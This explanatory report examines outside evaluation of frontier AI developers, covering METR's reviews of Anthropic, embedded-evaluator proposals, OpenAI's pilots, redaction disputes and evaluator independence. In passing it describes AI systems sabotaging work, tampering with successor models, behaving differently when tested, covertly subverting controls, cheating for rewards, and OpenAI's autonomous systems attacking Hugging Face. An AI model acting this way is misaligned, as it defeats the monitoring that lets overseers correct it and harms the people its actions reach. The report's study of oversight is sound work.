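Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The plan, published in November 2026, includes outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Critics worry that large developers favor such rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Illinois's $500 million threshold largely addresses this concern for audits because it exempts smaller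 companies.

A less obvious form of capture is possible in Illinois, where the developer writes the framework, chooses the auditor and redacts the report. An audit there could give official weight to standards that the industry set for itself. Audit firms have an interest too, since every new requirement creates work for them. These are good reasons to have someone else choose the auditor and set minimum criteria, but weaker reasons to have no audits, since developers would then control even more of what the public learns.

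An outside examination can involve large costs besides the examiner's fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office on his website, reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models while investigating an incident at that company. OpenAI provided the credits for free, which made the work affordable but also made METR depend on the company it was investigating. A law could require companies to provide such access in an amount fixed in advance, so that they could not reduce it in response to uncomfortable questions.

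Developers also worry about having to satisfy many different state laws. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" and note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a "common state-level regulatory model". Both assessments come from law firms, which can earn fees by helping companies comply.

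The state laws are similar so far. California, New York and Illinois all use the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs, and its definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 casualties instead of 50. The different reporting deadlines are inconvenient, but a company that always reports within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day limit. It would be more expensive for companies if several states required separate audits with different criteria. The states could prevent this by accepting one another's audits where the scope is substantially similar, as California's chatbot law already allows.

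## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish at AI companies

Some frontier developers already let outsiders test their models and check their safety claims, though Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The companies choose these evaluators and negotiate with them over what they may see and publish. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) compares the usual arrangement to AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

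### The companies' own practice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the members of this industry body use outside assessors. They do so for three purposes:

- Confirmation means checking the company's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or following the argument from the results to the conclusion.
- Robustness means testing the model with the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards.
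- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the company lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design a test.

Outside assessors can either supplement a company's staff or check its claims, so a company that says outsiders "assessed" its model should specify which they did.

The developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The Forum considers that targeted confirmation may be enough if a model is far from having dangerous abilities. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and training data and model weights should be protected. This reduces the risk of theft, but it suits an assessor with a narrow question better than one looking for unexpected problems, who can't know in advance which files will matter.

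### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR knew what the public version left out.

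A review like this can expose weak reasoning, but it relies on the evidence the company supplies. METR did not think its practices at the time would work if a developer tried to game the review. A full audit would have to test whether the evidence was complete, for example by drawing a random sample from Anthropic's records.

Anthropic also shared the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March 2026 METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of a report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI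 could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

Anthropic based much of that report on evidence it did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. An auditor would normally check this, because a company can make a weak case look stronger by choosing what to disclose.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

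METR's next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much more ambitious. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

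METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

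Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than removing it without telling them, but they still can't check the conclusions. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing secrets by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator.

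In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review is closer to an audit than the estimate of acceleration because it used the threshold as a criterion, although Anthropic had set that threshold.

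METR had also read a private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement wasn't necessarily false, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below 1.97. An outsider needed access to the private version to notice the difference.

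METR's access clearly grew between May and November, but it is harder to tell whether its criticism changed Anthropic's safeguards. Platforms audited under Europe's Digital Services Act must respond in writing to each of their auditors' recommendations, but no law required Anthropic to respond to METR.

### Embedded evaluation

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed that frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them to verify it. Anthropic would give these evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

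OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic named Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, though it said in the same announcement that such work should not be funded this way.

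More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
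- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conflict.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

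The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as leaders of organizations that hope to do this work. Like Amodei's proposal, the letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property. The main differences are the time limit and the requirement that an interest be "critical". Paying Faculty doesn't necessarily breach the letter's conditions, since it objects only to other business and to fees that depend on the result.

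### Closeness and cultural capture

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have used it internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could have tampered with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators can't judge those procedures from the model alone. Test results are also less reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

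Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, worries that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it harder to criticize the company's staff. He told Krywko that the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cultural capture means that examiners gradually adopt the outlook of the people they examine, even if nobody pays or threatens them.

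But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Together, his points support close but temporary contact rather than distance. An evaluator could send people into the company for a few months, then have colleagues who had never worked there review the evidence and write the conclusions. Embedding several organizations would also help, because they would be less likely to form the same friendships and overlook the same problems.

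Both critics also object to the company's right to redact. Chiodo said that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since some details should be redacted, such as instructions for a biological weapon or a way into the company's servers. Edwards makes a stronger objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If the company alone decides what counts as proprietary, the ban on removing unfavorable findings may have little effect, because the company can still remove the evidence that supports them.

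### The dispute over publication

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

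The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would reduce leaks but could make it harder to compare companies. Another was to have company employees watch evaluators at work, which would make it difficult for an evaluator to talk candidly with a worried engineer.

The companies defend secrecy partly on safety grounds. A new training method might show an evaluator why a company's models are improving so quickly, but publishing it could help every other developer speed up too. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between intellectual property and information about risk can lead to arguments and redactions. The companies also have commercial reasons for caution, since both may soon go public at enormous valuations.

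In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators already control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

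Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a new firm may reveal a secret by accident. But it gives the company the most control over the evaluators whose reliability the public knows least about. A company could guard against accidents by checking a draft for secrets, without needing the right to approve the rest.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations. The table is based on their announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

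| Assessor | Question | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
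| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitoring miss misbehavior in its largest training run based on rewards? | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

The pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the clearest criteria. It covers four subjects, and OpenAI has stated each as a claim that evidence could disprove, such as that models have not attempted to subvert its controls during internal use. This approach follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The company still decides which claims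 to make, so readers should also consider which claims are missing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work. It must approve each team member and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, but its board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full text.

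The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one of them. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn the least about the most important models. The committee will see these results, so they could still influence OpenAI's decisions.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, is glad that OpenAI is running the pilots voluntarily with credible partners. He concludes that the pilots do not fulfill Altman's pledge, but finds it plausible that they meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. He also thinks Goodfire's project resembles contract work, which seems fair because the assessment was written mainly for the company's own researchers. The project would count as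 supplementation in the Frontier Model Forum's terms.

### Whether employees can speak freely

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the staff's Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

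Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it couldn't see the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company block some of the evidence that documents are least likely to contain.

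A dispute at OpenAI in October had already raised the question of what staff may tell evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

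The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The two accounts may partly agree on the facts, since OpenAI could consider a message to METR a breach of policy while Korbak considered it ordinary work. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to read the messages and the policy, and find out how OpenAI had treated similar breaches in other departments.

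Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A written rule on what staff may share with evaluators, and through which channel, would protect both sides better than leaving each employee to guess.

### Evaluators' ties and funding

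Critics also question the evaluators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Some evaluators have also drawn criticism for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks.

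Curi gives two examples involving METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. A former Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. People in the field point out that it has always been small and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models.

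These two kinds of ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. A funder who worries about catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, while a spouse who works at the company, or the company itself as a future employer, might prefer reassuring ones. These biases would not reliably cancel out, so an evaluator should disclose both kinds of ties. Companies could also follow the open letter's advice and include evaluators with different funders and views, such as an accounting firm alongside METR.

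*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that some people sit on more than one evaluator's board and that the evaluators have many links to industry and effective altruist charities. For instance, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such connections are a reason to check an evaluator's work, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

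In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family ties. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating for a job at the company. The Forum could close most of these gaps with stricter disclosure rules and cooling-off periods.

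The influence of future access would be harder to deal with. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the company's permission to do its next study, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't remove this pressure. A paid auditor who wants to keep a client has a similar incentive. METR might survive financially if Anthropic ended the relationship, but it would lose the evidence that makes its work valuable. Charitable funding can't protect approved evaluators from losing access, but a legal right of access would.

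### The UK institute loses early access

Even a government evaluator can lose access when it relies on voluntary cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested frontier models before release. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now not submitted a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

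If the report is accurate, the companies were not necessarily trying to avoid scrutiny, since American officials still planned to test the models. But the public lost a second opinion before the release. The institute has no owner or client in the AI industry, so its findings would have been especially useful to compare with those of evaluators the companies chose.

### Reading a report by an evaluator the company chose

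Because companies select their evaluators, a critical report is usually stronger evidence than a favorable one. Suppose that evaluators chosen in this way would approve 95 percent of companies with adequate safeguards, but also 60 percent of companies with inadequate ones. If a reader initially thinks that adequate and inadequate safeguards are equally likely, the two possible reports have very different effects:

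Chance that safeguards are adequate after a favorable report = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 percent

Chance that safeguards are inadequate after a critical report = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89 percent

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An evaluator that has criticized a company before deserves more trust when it later approves something. METR agreed in November that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is more convincing because METR had rejected the company's reasoning in May. Anthropic gave METR broad access after that criticism, whereas X replaced its auditor after a critical report.

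The cases are less informative about the industry as a whole because they come mainly from two companies that volunteered, and OpenAI's pilots have not yet produced results. The companies that most need outside examination may be the least willing to invite it. An evaluator that rejects a company's terms has no report to publish, so the harshest restrictions may never become public.
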